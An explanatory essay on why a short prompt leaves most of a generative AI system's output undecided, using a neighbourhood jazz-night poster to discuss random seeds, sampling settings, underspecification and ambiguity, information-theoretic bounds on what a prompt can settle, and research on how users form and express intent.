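# Why a short prompt does not settle what a creative AI system makes

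## What it means to control a creative system with a prompt

A generative AI system is a computer program that produces new text, images, music, code or page layouts from an instruction called a prompt, which is usually a sentence or two of text. Well-known examples are ChatGPT, which mostly writes, and Midjourney, which makes pictures. A person's intent is what they want from the result, including things they never typed and things they have not yet decided. A finished picture involves far more choices than a sentence can specify, so the prompt expresses only part of the intent.

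Suppose the organiser of a small local concert types, "Make a poster for our neighbourhood jazz night on Friday, warm and inviting." Within a couple of minutes, the system produces a poster. It may well be good, but whether it matches what the organiser had in mind depends on how the system gets from the sentence to the picture.

### One prompt, many possible outputs

The neural network inside such a system is called a *deep generative model*. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the technique behind many image generators, defines these models as networks that learn a probability distribution over data such as images or text. Developers treat a large collection of real examples as samples from an unknown distribution, p_data. They then adjust the network's parameters to bring its own distribution, p_φ, as close to p_data as they can. A standard measure of closeness,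 the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data. Training on it therefore pushes the model to keep some probability on every kind of example in the collection. To generate something new, the program draws a sample from p_φ.

A prompt c conditions the model's distribution over outputs, so that each possible output x has probability p_φ(x | c). For the jazz poster, a huge number of outputs have a real chance of appearing, such as a saxophone on an amber background, a piano by a lit window, or a crowd under paper lanterns. Adding words to the prompt changes the distribution and ideally narrows it, but a random draw still determines which poster the model produces.

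A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image step by step. The noise comes from a random number generator, which is initialised with a whole number called the seed. Adobe's image generator, Firefly, picks a random seed for every image. According to Adobe's *Understanding Firefly API Seeds*, the same seed with the same prompt and presets gives the same image every time. Midjourney also uses a new random seed unless the user supplies one. An organiser who types the same prompt twice will therefore normally get two different posters.

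The largest test of how much the seed matters is *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024). Researchers ran 22,512 prompts with each of 1,024 seeds on two image models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, producing about 46 million images. They trained a classifier to identify the seed from the image alone, and it was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with about once in a thousand tries for random guessing. Some seeds tended to produce grey images, a band of white sky or a border, whatever the prompt. When the researchers changed only the adjective in front of an object, the object's position, size and depth in the frame stayed much the same for a given seed. Both models are several generations old, so current ones may not share these particular tendencies. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly reports that the starting noise strongly affects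 colour palettes and poses, regardless of the prompt's subject. On the jazz poster, the double bass's size and whether it stands left or right may depend on a seed that nobody chose.

The tests in *VisualPrompter* (2025) seem to conflict with this, since runs with five different seeds gave nearly identical scores. The paper's explanation is that random variation may affect layout but hardly changes the content stated in the prompt. The two results are compatible because the seed mostly affects what the prompt leaves unspecified. The scores are also averages over more than a thousand prompts, so they can stay nearly the same even when individual pictures vary a good deal. The seed is still a poor way to direct the image, though. Midjourney tells users in *Seeds* that seeds have the least impact on the final image, cannot store a style, and may stop working as expected after a break.

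A language model writes its output one token at a time, each token a word or part of one. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a sampling setting determines how one is chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a share p of the probability. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time". They set top-p to 0.9 and temperature to 1.0, values that leave much to chance.

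### Tasks without a right answer

This matters mainly because some requests have no single correct answer. A closed task has one answer, which anyone can check. For example, someone who asks for the square root of 144 wants 12, and a good model should put nearly all its probability on that answer. An open-ended task has many acceptable answers, and the person who asked judges them.

Open-ended requests are common. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 real single-message requests to GPT-4. It classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. Creative content was the largest category of open-ended request, at 58 per cent. These proportions are a rough guide to what people ask for, because the researchers kept only short requests in English and relied on a model to sort them.

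They also had 25 people judge each example independently. The raters often disagreed about which of two responses to the same open-ended request was better, so there is often no agreed ranking that a system could learn and apply to everyone. The poster is harder still to judge, because a panel of strangers doesn't know that the concert takes place in a courtyard full of children. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) represents this mathematically by giving each use of a system its own reward function, which scores every possible output by how well it serves that user's purpose. Two organisers can type identical words and have quite different reward functions, so a system that receives only the words can satisfy both only by luck.

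### What the jazz poster leaves open

The organiser's sentence does settle a few things. The result should be a poster, the event is a neighbourhood jazz night, the day is Friday, and the mood is warm and inviting. Midjourney's *Prompt Basics* has a list of details that a user may want to state: subject, medium, environment, lighting, colour, mood and composition. The jazz prompt covers mood and perhaps half of subject. An open decision is a choice that the output must embody and that the prompt does not settle, and a dozen of them are easy to find here:

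- what the picture shows (a band, one instrument, the street, or no picture at all)
- the medium, such as a photograph, a painting or lettering alone
- the period or tradition that the style recalls
- the colours
- the lighting and the time of day
- the framing and the camera angle
- whether people appear, and if so their age, dress and skin colour
- the typeface
- the wording of the headline
- which practical facts appear, such as the hour, the address and the price
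- which element is largest and catches the eye first
- the size and orientation of the sheet

The system cannot leave most of these blank. Lettering has to be in some typeface, and a photograph has to have some camera angle. A system's default is the choice it makes when nothing in the prompt points elsewhere. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) sort the contents of an image into explicit, implicit and background entities. Explicit entities are in the prompt. Implicit ones are absent from it but likely to appear in the image, such as a fork in a picture of breakfast. Background entities, such as style, location and time of day, shape the whole image. On the poster, the jazz night is explicit, a saxophone is implicit, and the evening light is background. The hour and the address differ from the rest because they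 are facts that good taste cannot supply, so if the poster reads "8 pm", the system has made that up.

Such a prompt is underspecified, meaning that many outputs satisfy it but the user would accept only some of them. Hahn and colleagues distinguish this from ambiguity, where the words have more than one meaning. Their example of missing information is "A breakfast plate", which suggests different food in different cultures although nobody misunderstands the words. Ambiguity is one of several sources of underspecification, and the jazz prompt has some of it too. "Warm" can mean friendly, or it can mean reds and ambers, so an organiser who meant the first may receive a poster dominated by those colours.

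### Three ways to miss

A poster can disappoint for reasons other than a vague prompt. Three things can go wrong, and they need different remedies.

A prompt may leave out part of what the user wants. For example, an organiser asks for a warm poster for jazz on Friday, hoping for a drawing of a courtyard, and gets a moody photograph of a saxophonist in a red-lit club. The poster fits the request, since red light can count as warm, but the request didn't specify the medium or the subject. This is underspecification, and the organiser can fix it by giving more information.

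The system may not have followed the prompt. It might misspell "Friday" as "Firday", or include a saxophone when the organiser has written "no saxophone". Midjourney warns users that a prompt for a party with "no cake" may still produce a cake. OpenAI's *image generation* guide lists precise text placement and clarity among its current image models' remaining weaknesses, along with placing elements where layout matters, and a poster needs both. Vafa and colleagues have some evidence on how often results stray from the wording. They showed people an image made by a model, asked them to prompt the same model to reproduce it, and had separate judges compare each prompt with the original and the new image. Averaged over ten models, the judges found that 54 per cent of first prompts described the original better than the image the prompt produced. I would not call that a failure rate, because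 people wrote their prompts while looking at the original, so some tilt towards it is natural even when a model follows the prompt well.

The system may also be unable to make what the organiser wants. An A3 sheet at 300 dots per inch, a common resolution for print, takes 3,508 by 4,961 pixels, or about 17.4 million. OpenAI's current models allow at most 3,840 pixels on either edge and 8,294,400 in total. They also can't make an ordinary pixel image of a banner four times as wide as it is tall, because the ratio may not exceed three to one. A better description of the poster doesn't change these limits. To get round them, the organiser can enlarge a smaller file in another program, or ask for SVG, a format that stores shapes instead of pixels and scales to any size.

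Only the missing courtyard is a case of underspecification. But the organiser may not be able to tell from a single bad poster which problem they have. Vafa and colleagues, who tested ten models that all predate the ones in OpenAI's guide, criticise earlier evaluations for a similar confusion between what a model cannot produce and what a user cannot steer it to produce. Running the same prompt several times helps a little. If a courtyard drawing turns up among the nightclub photographs, the system can make one and the prompt left the choice open. If "Friday" is right on some posters and wrong on others, the system follows the instruction unreliably. If something never appears, the cause remains uncertain.

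### Control in plain words

Controlling a system means reliably getting the output you want with the inputs you have. Getting a good poster once by luck does not meet that standard, and neither does a perfect poster that only an expert with special software could have produced.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter definition of control from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes. It treats a conversation with a generative model as a process that starts from an opening prompt and moves with each further input. It measures some property of the output, such as the number of musicians on a poster. A value is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of inputs leads to it. The system is controllable on a set of values if users can reach all of them from every opening. Suppose an organiser who began with "jazz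 night poster" can get to four musicians, while one who began with "a lone saxophonist" never can, whatever they type next. Four musicians is reachable from the first opening but not from the second, so the system is not controllable on that value.

Cheng and colleagues' definition concerns whether a suitable input exists. They deliberately set aside how to choose it, which is most of the organiser's work. A prompt that would produce the right poster is of little use if the organiser can't find it before Friday. Vafa and colleagues use "steerability" to mean how well a person can guide a model to their goal, which is closer to the everyday meaning of control.

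### How people direct these systems in late 2026

Users still usually start with text. Midjourney explains that short prompts let its default style "fill in the gaps", and that fewer details bring more variety and less control. On the same page, it recommends short, simple prompts and warns that long lists of instructions can confuse the process. A user who wants more control therefore has to add detail and find out by trial how much is too much.

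After the first image, users can request changes in conversation. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a picture of a cat hugging an otter is followed by the instruction "Now make it look realistic". The model chooses whether to edit the existing picture or create a new one, unless the application's developer has set this in advance. Users can also limit a change to one region with a mask, an overlay that marks the area to edit. Pictures can serve as instructions too. Midjourney accepts reference images that influence the content or style of a new image, and OpenAI's models take images as input alongside text.

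OpenAI also offers settings for size, quality and background, each with an "auto" option that leaves the choice to the model. A newer setting, complexity, controls how much the model plans before it renders. A high value can help with dense text and complex layouts, but OpenAI cautions that it can also introduce unwanted changes. OpenAI's *GPT Image Generation Models Prompting Guide* (April 2026) describes the company's image models as suited to "highly controllable creative workflows". This is the vendor's description of its own product, and its current guide lists weaknesses that qualify the claim.

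Agents take over more of the work. An agent is a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal and can use other programs as tools. In OpenAI's interface, a general-purpose language model can already call the image generator in the middle of a longer task. With a full agent, the organiser might ask for all the publicity for the jazz night, meaning a poster, a flyer and a web page. The agent would write the prompts for the image generator itself, and the organiser might see none of them. Leaving a series of decisions to a system without reviewing each one is called delegation.

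## How much information a short prompt leaves out

Someone or something has to make the choices that the prompt leaves open, whether the organiser checks every draft of the jazz poster or hands the whole job to an agent. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures these choices in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. A choice among eight equally likely typefaces amounts to three bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions always identify the right one.

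### A prompt cannot settle more than it contains

Write X for the poster that the organiser wants and P for the prompt. Before the prompt arrives, the system does not know X, although some posters are likelier wishes than others. The entropy of X measures this uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the organiser wants poster x, and the sum runs over all possible posters. The result is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions a perfect questioner would need to identify the poster.

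Once the system has the prompt, some uncertainty remains. Its average over all the prompts that organisers might send is the conditional entropy, H(X|P). The mutual information, I(X;P), is the amount by which the prompt has reduced the uncertainty, so the total splits into two parts:

H(X) = I(X;P) + H(X|P)

Mutual information is symmetric, which means that it also equals H(P) − H(P|X). The last term is the uncertainty about the wording that would remain for someone who already knew which poster the organiser wanted. It cannot be negative, so I(X;P) is at most H(P), and the uncertainty that the prompt leaves behind has a floor:

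H(X|P) ≥ H(X) − H(P)

A prompt usually settles less than this limit allows, because some of its information concerns only the wording. An organiser with one particular poster in mind might type either "warm" or "cosy" and begin with either "Make" or "Design". Those choices add to H(P) without narrowing down the poster.

### The jazz poster in bits

Suppose a finished poster involves forty independent decisions, each with eight equally likely options. These numbers are invented, but forty is a modest figure, since a dozen open decisions were already apparent from a quick look at the poster. Each decision takes three bits to specify, so H(X) is 120 bits.

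The organiser's prompt has 76 characters, counting spaces and punctuation: "Make a poster for our neighbourhood jazz night on Friday, warm and inviting." Converting that length to bits requires an estimate of how much information each character of English carries. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated this by asking people to guess unfamiliar text letter by letter. When the guesser could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right about 80 per cent of the time. Shannon calculated that each new letter then carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, or of the order of one bit. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used language models to estimate about 3.7 bits per token, which agrees with Shannon's figure because a token covers three or four characters.

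At one bit per character, the prompt carries about 76 bits, which leaves at least 44 of the 120 bits undetermined. Those 44 bits correspond to 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion, equally likely posters. Direct counting gives the same answer, since there are roughly 2⁷⁶ typical English sentences of this length and 2¹²⁰ posters, or about 18 trillion posters per sentence on average.

The figure of 44 bits is very rough, because Shannon's low rate applies in the middle of a text and the opening letters are harder to guess. By his bounds, the first letter carries between 3.2 and 4.0 bits, and the first fifteen together carry between 23 and 37. If the other 61 characters of the jazz prompt follow his rate for long passages, the whole sentence carries somewhere between 60 and 116 bits. At the top of that range, the prompt leaves only four bits open, which allows sixteen different posters. But phrases such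 as "Make a poster for" are predictable in requests to an image system, so they carry less information there than they would in a random page of English.

### Why one word can settle many choices

The most important assumption is that all eight options are equally likely. People who organise jazz nights have fairly predictable tastes, and a system trained on many posters has learned a good deal about them. Suppose each decision is predictable enough to carry one bit instead of three. With eight options, this happens when one favourite is right about 86 per cent of the time and the other seven share the rest equally. H(X) then drops to 40 bits. The prompt's 76 bits exceed this, so the bound no longer rules out a perfect match. With no prompt at all, a system that always picked the favourite would get about 34 of the forty decisions right on average, and all forty right in about one poster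 in 500.

The number of bits needed to describe a poster now depends on how unusual it is. In the most efficient code, an option with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so the favourite takes about 0.2 bits and each of the others about 5.6. A poster that follows convention on all forty decisions needs only 9 bits, one with ten unusual choices needs about 63, and one with twenty needs about 117. A short prompt can therefore be enough for an organiser with ordinary wishes and far too little for one with unusual wishes, even if both write equally well.

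Decisions also tend to come in groups. Someone who asks for a "noir" poster probably wants black and white or muted colours, hard shadows, a night-time street, a low camera angle and lettering that recalls old film titles. Ten such decisions would amount to 30 bits if they were independent. If people's wishes on those ten always matched one of 256 familiar combinations, the uncertainty would be only 8 bits, because naming the combination would settle all ten. One uncommon word can easily supply that much information. Shannon's rule of thumb gives the nth most common word a probability of about 0.1/n, so the 8,000th turns up about once in 80,000 words and carries about 16 bits, twice the 8 bits needed.

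The word "noir" works only if the organiser and the system share the packages. Shannon described a similar arrangement in a thought experiment. A person guesses the letters of a passage, and a dash replaces each letter guessed correctly, leaving only the missed letters. An identical twin of the guesser could restore the whole text from this version, because the twin would make the same guesses at the same points. Shannon added that the twin "must be mathematically, not just biologically identical". An image model is at best an approximate twin of its user. If the organiser associates "noir" with the covers of French crime novels and the model has learned it mainly from American films, the word will still settle ten decisions, but several will be wrong.

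### The dearth of the author

In *Endless Forms Most Similar*, Max Kreminski (2025), a researcher at Santa Clara University and Midjourney, asks how much of the result comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Kreminski assumes that people who make art for an audience usually want to convey something, though this intent may be vague at first and take shape as they work. Writing a 1,500-word text therefore takes about 1,500 decisions about words, or slightly fewer because grammar forces some of them. The total is usually much higher, because the writer also decides on characters, evidence, order and tone. In the past, writers could hardly lengthen a text without deciding which words to add. Now a one-sentence instruction can produce the whole piece, which then contains little of the writer's intent for its length. Kreminski calls this the "dearth of the author".

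One of Kreminski's examples is the request "write me a story about a cat pirate". It has 35 characters, or about 35 bits at Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per character of English. A story of 1,500 words has about 8,250 characters, counting spaces and using Shannon's average of 4.5 letters per word. If the story is as unpredictable as the English Shannon tested, it contains about 8,250 bits, and the request accounts for at most 0.4 per cent of them. The model and its random draws have to supply the rest. Kreminski also shows four images made from the words "cat pirate", which show little beyond a typical cat and a typical pirate. Three versions with more precise specifications suggest particular places and stories.

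Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, developed a way to measure such a share for individual texts. They first calculate how surprising the output is to a language model that has not seen the user's input, then how surprising it is to the same model with the input. The difference, divided by the first figure, is the share of the output's information that they attribute to the person:

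share = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

In this formula, y is the output, x is the input, and I is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns. In two examples from real conversations with ChatGPT, the share was 92.86 per cent for an editing request and 16.14 per cent for a creative-writing request. In the paper's own tests, the share fell, as expected, when the model received less input. For poems, the inputs ranged from a complete poem to polish, through a summary of about 48 words, to a title of about four words.

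In 1,500 pairs of texts, human annotators agreed with the measure about which text contained more human contribution in 95.93 per cent of cases. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than ten percentage points. The method applies only to text, and Xie and colleagues warn against treating the share as a measure of creativity. A short phrase may contain the idea that makes a story worth reading, yet score lower than a long list of routine details. The measure also leaves out work done after generation. Kreminski points out that some artists discard dozens of images before accepting one, and that the finished picture does not show those choices.

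### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

Long before large neural networks, people who wrote programs to generate game worlds noticed that endless variety can be dull. Kate Compton calls this the "10,000 bowls of oatmeal" problem. As Emily Short retells it in *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (2016), anyone can pour 10,000 bowls of plain oatmeal in which every oat lies in a different place. It is much harder to make the differences matter to an audience.

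Kreminski argues that the oatmeal problem and the dearth of the author have the same cause, a shortage of information. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a thousand zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it, while a random string of the same length has high complexity because the program has to contain the whole string.

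Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, proved a relation between a generator's size and the complexity of what it can make. Let |G| be the length of the generator's code in bits, N the number of different outputs it can produce, and K* the Kolmogorov complexity of the most complex one. Then:

log₂ N ≤ K* ≤ |G| + log₂ N

The upper limit holds because running G on the right input reproduces any of its outputs, and log₂ N bits are enough to specify the input. The lower limit holds because N different outputs need N different descriptions, and there are too few short descriptions to cover them all.

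A developer who wants more complex outputs will eventually reach the upper limit. They can get past it by adding knowledge to the code, as the makers of the game *Minecraft* probably did when they added villages to its worlds. The old and new versions both used a 64-bit seed, so each could produce at most 2⁶⁴ worlds. It is easier to combine existing parts at random, but this adds a huge number of outputs without adding knowledge about what makes them interesting. Rabii and Cook say this is "highly likely" to produce oatmeal, meaning outputs that differ but seem alike. Their theorem does not prove this, and they left neural networks to future work.

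Kreminski extends the argument to generators such as image models by treating the trained model m as fixed and the prompt p as the part that the user can vary. With s for the random seed and y for the output, the argument gives this bound:

K(y | m) ≤ |p| + |s| + c

The left side is the length of the shortest description of the output for someone who already has the model. The constant c covers the short instruction to run the model on the prompt and seed. The bound is true for any generator whose output depends only on the prompt and seed, but Kreminski concludes more from it than it supports.

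Kreminski says the amount of information in the prompt "directly maps" to the complexity of the most complex possible output. The inequality only sets a maximum, so an organiser can add a paragraph of polite phrases, or details the model ignores, and get the same poster. The bound also assumes the model is already available. Without that assumption, the pictures a short prompt produces can count as very complex, because the model contributes what it learned in training.

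Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a description, not how different two things look. Kreminski's further expectation, that outputs will look more alike as they grow larger relative to the input, therefore doesn't follow. A single bit in the seed could decide between a saxophonist in a nightclub and a drawing of a courtyard. Two screens of random coloured dots differ in millions of bits but look the same to most people. Oatmeal is also complex in this sense, since describing the position of every oat takes a long program. *oatmeal spice* (2026), an article on generated art, argues that removing things can make a generator's results more interesting than adding content would, so more possibilities need not mean more visible variety.

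In a footnote, Kreminski treats the seed as a few extra bits with negligible influence on the analysis, because every run draws a similar amount of randomness. That is reasonable for judging how much intent the user has supplied, but less so for judging whether results will be alike. A 32-bit seed allows more than four billion outputs from one prompt, and the bound does not require them to resemble one another. If they do, as researchers have found for some kinds of request, it is because of what the model has learned and how the program samples from it.

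*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that short inputs produce thin results. In the theories of both Shannon and Kolmogorov, a fixed procedure cannot increase the total information in its input. But an observer with limited computing power may find more to learn in the output. The paper tested simple rules that transform data. One rule produced little unpredictable noise or learnable structure, another produced mostly noise, and a third produced a mixture of both. Likewise, a poster may contain much that is new to a viewer, even though anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed could in theory reproduce it.

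What does follow concerns the link between the poster and this particular organiser. The model is the same for everyone, and the program draws the seed without regard to who is asking. If the prompt is all that the system has from the organiser, then for an output Y:

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;P)

The poster cannot reflect the organiser's wishes more closely than the prompt does. This supports Kreminski's practical conclusion that extra randomness may produce more varied outputs but gives the user no more control over them. Providing both variety and control requires more information from the user.

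### Whether the missing details matter

An organiser may not care about most of the 44 missing bits. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers seeking perfect accuracy make a map as large as the empire it shows. A prompt that fixed every detail of an image might likewise have to be as large as the image itself. At 24 bits per pixel, a common format, an uncompressed description of the largest image that OpenAI's current models allow would take about 199 million bits, or roughly 199 million characters of English. Nobody needs a prompt that long, and the paper describes good prompts as "abstractive", meaning that they state what is essential and leave the rest implicit.

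The objection is right about the size of the gap, because the organiser needs only a poster they would accept, not one exact poster out of 2¹²⁰. If four of the eight options for each decision are acceptable, each decision needs one bit instead of three, and the total is 40 bits. If only ten of the forty decisions matter to the organiser, the total is 30 bits. A list that names those ten decisions and sets each one takes about 60 bits, which still fits within the rough capacity of a 76-character sentence.

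So a prompt as short as the organiser's could in principle be enough, but in practice that depends on what the organiser uses the words for. The organiser did not mention the courtyard, so nothing in the prompt indicates that the setting matters more than the typeface. Which details matter also depends on what the picture is for. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a picture of a family at breakfast. The wood of the table is a trivial detail for most uses, but in an advertisement for a furniture catalogue it may matter more than the food.

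Researchers tested how often a system can guess what someone has left out of a request. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and fifteen details from each, choosing important details more often than minor ones, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, had to reconstruct the full description without asking any questions. Over 78 test cases, it recovered 14.8 per cent of the hidden details. A larger model might do better, and the test is stricter than most real requests because only the details of one particular photograph counted as correct. Someone who just wanted a picture of a family at breakfast might have been happy with many of the wrong guesses.

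A user's indifference also resolves only part of Kreminski's concern. An organiser who is happy with any typeface loses nothing when the model chooses one, but the choice still doesn't express anything of the organiser's own. That may be acceptable for a poster meant to draw people to a courtyard on Friday, but it matters more in a poem or a personal illustration, where the audience may take small choices as signs of what the author meant.

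## What users leave unsaid and what they have not yet decided

The calculation of missing bits was based on the assumption that the organiser had a particular poster in mind before writing the prompt. That is right for some open decisions, such as the concert's start time, which the organiser knew but didn't type. It is doubtful for others, because someone who has never thought about typefaces has no preference that a longer prompt could have conveyed. One way to sort the gaps is to imagine a friend asking the organiser about each open decision. The organiser could answer some questions immediately, but would need to see a few options before answering others.

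### Words with two readings

If the friend asks whether "warm" means friendly or full of reds and ambers, the organiser can answer at once. But writers rarely notice that their wording is ambiguous, because they have only their intended reading in mind.

Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues built the Text-to-image Ambiguity Benchmark (TAB), a collection of 1,200 ambiguous prompts with 4,690 descriptions of scenes they could refer to (*Resolving Ambiguities in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, 2023). Six main types of ambiguity account for 865 of the prompts. The examples here follow the definitions in an earlier version of the paper, *Is the Elephant Flying?* (2022).

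| Type | Prompts | Example | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 74 | "The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate" | whether the girl has the plate or it is on the shelf |
| Verb phrase | 243 | "The girl hits the boy holding a birthday cake" | who is holding the cake |
| Conjunction | 127 | "The girl looks at the red butterfly and bird" | whether the bird is red too |
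| Anaphora (a pronoun) | 21 | "The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is red" | which animal is red |
| Ellipsis (missing words) | 45 | "The wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat" | whether the cat eats or the wolf eats it |
| Fairness | 355 | "An image of a doctor" | the doctor's sex, age and skin colour |

The other 335 prompts are more complex versions, combinations of types and miscellaneous cases. Fairness, the largest type, counts as omission under Hahn and colleagues' distinction, since nobody misunderstands the word "doctor".

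To test whether clarification helps, the researchers assigned each prompt an intended reading, such as a green bird. A small language model generated a question ("Is the bird green?"), a person answered according to that reading, and the program added the answer to the prompt. Two image models of the time, OpenAI's DALL-E and DALL-E Mega, generated four images from each version of the prompt. Across more than 15,000 images, clarification improved the match with the intended reading by more than 11 per cent on average.

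The gain was uneven. Clarified prompts did worse than ambiguous ones when the ambiguity involved prepositional phrases, which Mehrabi and colleagues attribute to the models' general difficulty with prepositions. Prompts with ellipsis remained difficult because they called for several creatures in a complicated arrangement. In such cases, the system fails to follow the prompt even after the user has removed the ambiguity.

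Those models are now old, and the researchers wrote the prompts to be ambiguous, so TAB cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary requests have this problem. But even a perfect model would face it, because the sentence about the bird and the butterfly doesn't specify which animal to colour.

Image models can also draw both readings at once, which a human illustrator would be unlikely to do. The mixed picture doesn't suit the user, whichever reading they had in mind. *Visualizing Ambiguity* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3 on ten prompts with an ambiguous sentence structure, with each model making ten pictures per prompt. Of the 200 pictures, 91 mixed the two readings, and only 60 showed just the reading that most of ten human volunteers preferred. The study is small, and the researchers judged the pictures themselves.

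### What seems too obvious to mention

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pondoc and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a retirement toast for someone called Taylor. A person could simply say "Write a retirement toast" to a colleague who knows Taylor well and has been to many such parties, because the colleague knows the rest. A chatbot given the same words is likely to produce a competent toast that would suit almost anyone.

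The jazz organiser leaves things out for the same reason. Everybody on the street knows that the concert takes place in a courtyard and that much of the audience is under ten, so it doesn't occur to the organiser to mention it. The friend could find this out in a minute, but would have to think of asking.

People also tend to name the thing they want and leave out what it is for. Subramonyam and colleagues mention a request to cut a two-page text to one page. Which points and nuances to keep depends on who will read the summary and why. Similarly, the poster's lettering has to be legible from across the road if it is going in a shop window, but it can be much smaller if the neighbours will read it on their phones. The organiser knows where people will see the poster, and a few words about that would settle the size of the lettering, the amount of text and probably the layout.

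### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

The organiser may recognise the right amber on sight, or feel that a headline looks stiff, and still be unable to describe it in a prompt. Trained people have this difficulty too. Peng (2024), in *Designing Expressive Interaction with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that visually oriented professionals seem to find refining text by rules counter-intuitive, especially while they are still exploring ideas. Peng built a moodboard tool that accepts images and colours as well as words, and compared it with a text-only version in sessions with 12 professional designers. According to Peng, splitting the prompt into these parts let the designers express their intentions and explore connections between images.

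Practised skills are also hard to describe. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. People leave out steps because they normally rely on seeing the half-made sandwich to remember what comes next. A designer who always spaces headlines by eye knows how to do it, but has much the same problem describing it in a prompt.

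### Wishes that form during the work

Some of the friend's questions have no answer yet. The organiser may have no opinion on whether the poster should look old or new, then form a firm one within seconds of seeing two drafts.

Kreminski and Chung (2024), in *Intent Elicitation in Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity*, give three reasons why creative software fails to infer what its users want. The first is *underexpression*, where users state only part of what they want. The second is *fixation*, where all their actions serve one narrow way of reaching a goal, so the goal stays hidden. For example, an organiser who keeps asking for a bigger saxophone may want people to notice the poster from across the street. The third is *uncertainty*, where users do not know part of their own intent and so cannot state it.

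A short prompt can look the same in all three cases, but the sensible response differs. A system can draw out a wish the organiser has but didn't mention. If the organiser has no wish yet, pressing for details may only produce an answer made up on the spot. Kreminski and Chung therefore want user and system to communicate about the intent itself, for instance through questions.

The evidence on uncertainty comes from Patchwork, a shared canvas on which people invent story worlds with AI help. Early versions aimed to give users as much direct control as possible. In testing, users rarely arrived with a developed idea of their world and worked out what they wanted as they went along. The testing was informal, and people have more room to improvise when inventing a world for fun than when advertising a concert. Still, the results suggest that a tool built only to carry out existing wishes will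 leave some users stuck.

### The gulf of envisioning

Long before chatbots, the design researcher Donald Norman described two gaps between people and machines. The *gulf of execution* lies between what a person wants and the actions the machine accepts. The *gulf of evaluation* lies between what the machine displays and what the person understands of it. In Norman's account, a person using a machine first sets a goal and then forms an intention. Subramonyam and colleagues observe that interface research has mostly taken the intention for granted. Someone who clicks "Bold", for example, has already decided to make a word bold, and the button does exactly that.

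A prompt box gives no such guidance. Suppose the goal is an encyclopaedia article about chocolate. The user has to come up with more specific intentions, such as a section on ethical cacao farming, while imagining the article that would result. The *gulf of envisioning* is the gap between having the goal and being able to formulate those intentions for the model. Subramonyam and colleagues divide it into three parts:

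- The *capability gap* is, in the 2023 draft, not knowing whether the model can do the task. The published version puts more weight on the difficulty of specifying how to do it. The jazz organiser may not know whether the system can letter an address correctly.
- The *language gap*, which the published version renames the *instruction gap*, is the difficulty of finding words that produce the intended effect. The organiser remembers a festival poster from years ago and doesn't know what to call its style.
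- The *intentionality gap* opens when users state only a goal and begin by judging the result. Because they have not planned the work themselves, they have little to compare it with. The organiser looks at a finished poster and cannot say whether a better one is possible, or what would make it better.

On this account, a short prompt can be reasonable, because planning a toast takes effort and a model trained on many toasts will often return an adequate one. But people tend to fixate on the first solution they see, so a user who wants something better but hasn't decided what may polish the first draft and never consider a different one. Subramonyam and colleagues infer this from earlier research on human problem solving, so it remains a prediction about prompting.

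Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels studied artists who had to make a still-life drawing. Those who handled and rearranged the objects and tried different viewpoints produced drawings that experts rated as more original and of higher quality. These artists also had more professional success years later. Exploring may have improved the drawings, or the better artists may have been more inclined to explore.

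Newer models have not closed the gulf. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists it as a core challenge and recommends interfaces that make guidance easier and models that understand their users better.

### Why a brief cannot be complete in advance

Decades before people wrote prompts for AI systems, design theorists were arguing about clients who had not yet decided what they wanted. In design, the equivalent of a prompt is the brief, which tells the designer what the client wants the work to achieve.

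In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, compared well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem, such as a sliding-tile puzzle, has a clear test for a solution and a known set of moves. An ill-structured problem, such as designing a house, has neither at the start. Simon considered the boundary between the two vague and fluid, and saw no reason to think that AI would need fundamentally new methods to solve ill-structured problems. In his example, an architect divides the design of a house into smaller problems. Working on each one brings further requirements to mind, and these give the next small problem a clear structure. The design as a whole stays ill-structured, even though the architect is nearly always working on a well-structured problem.

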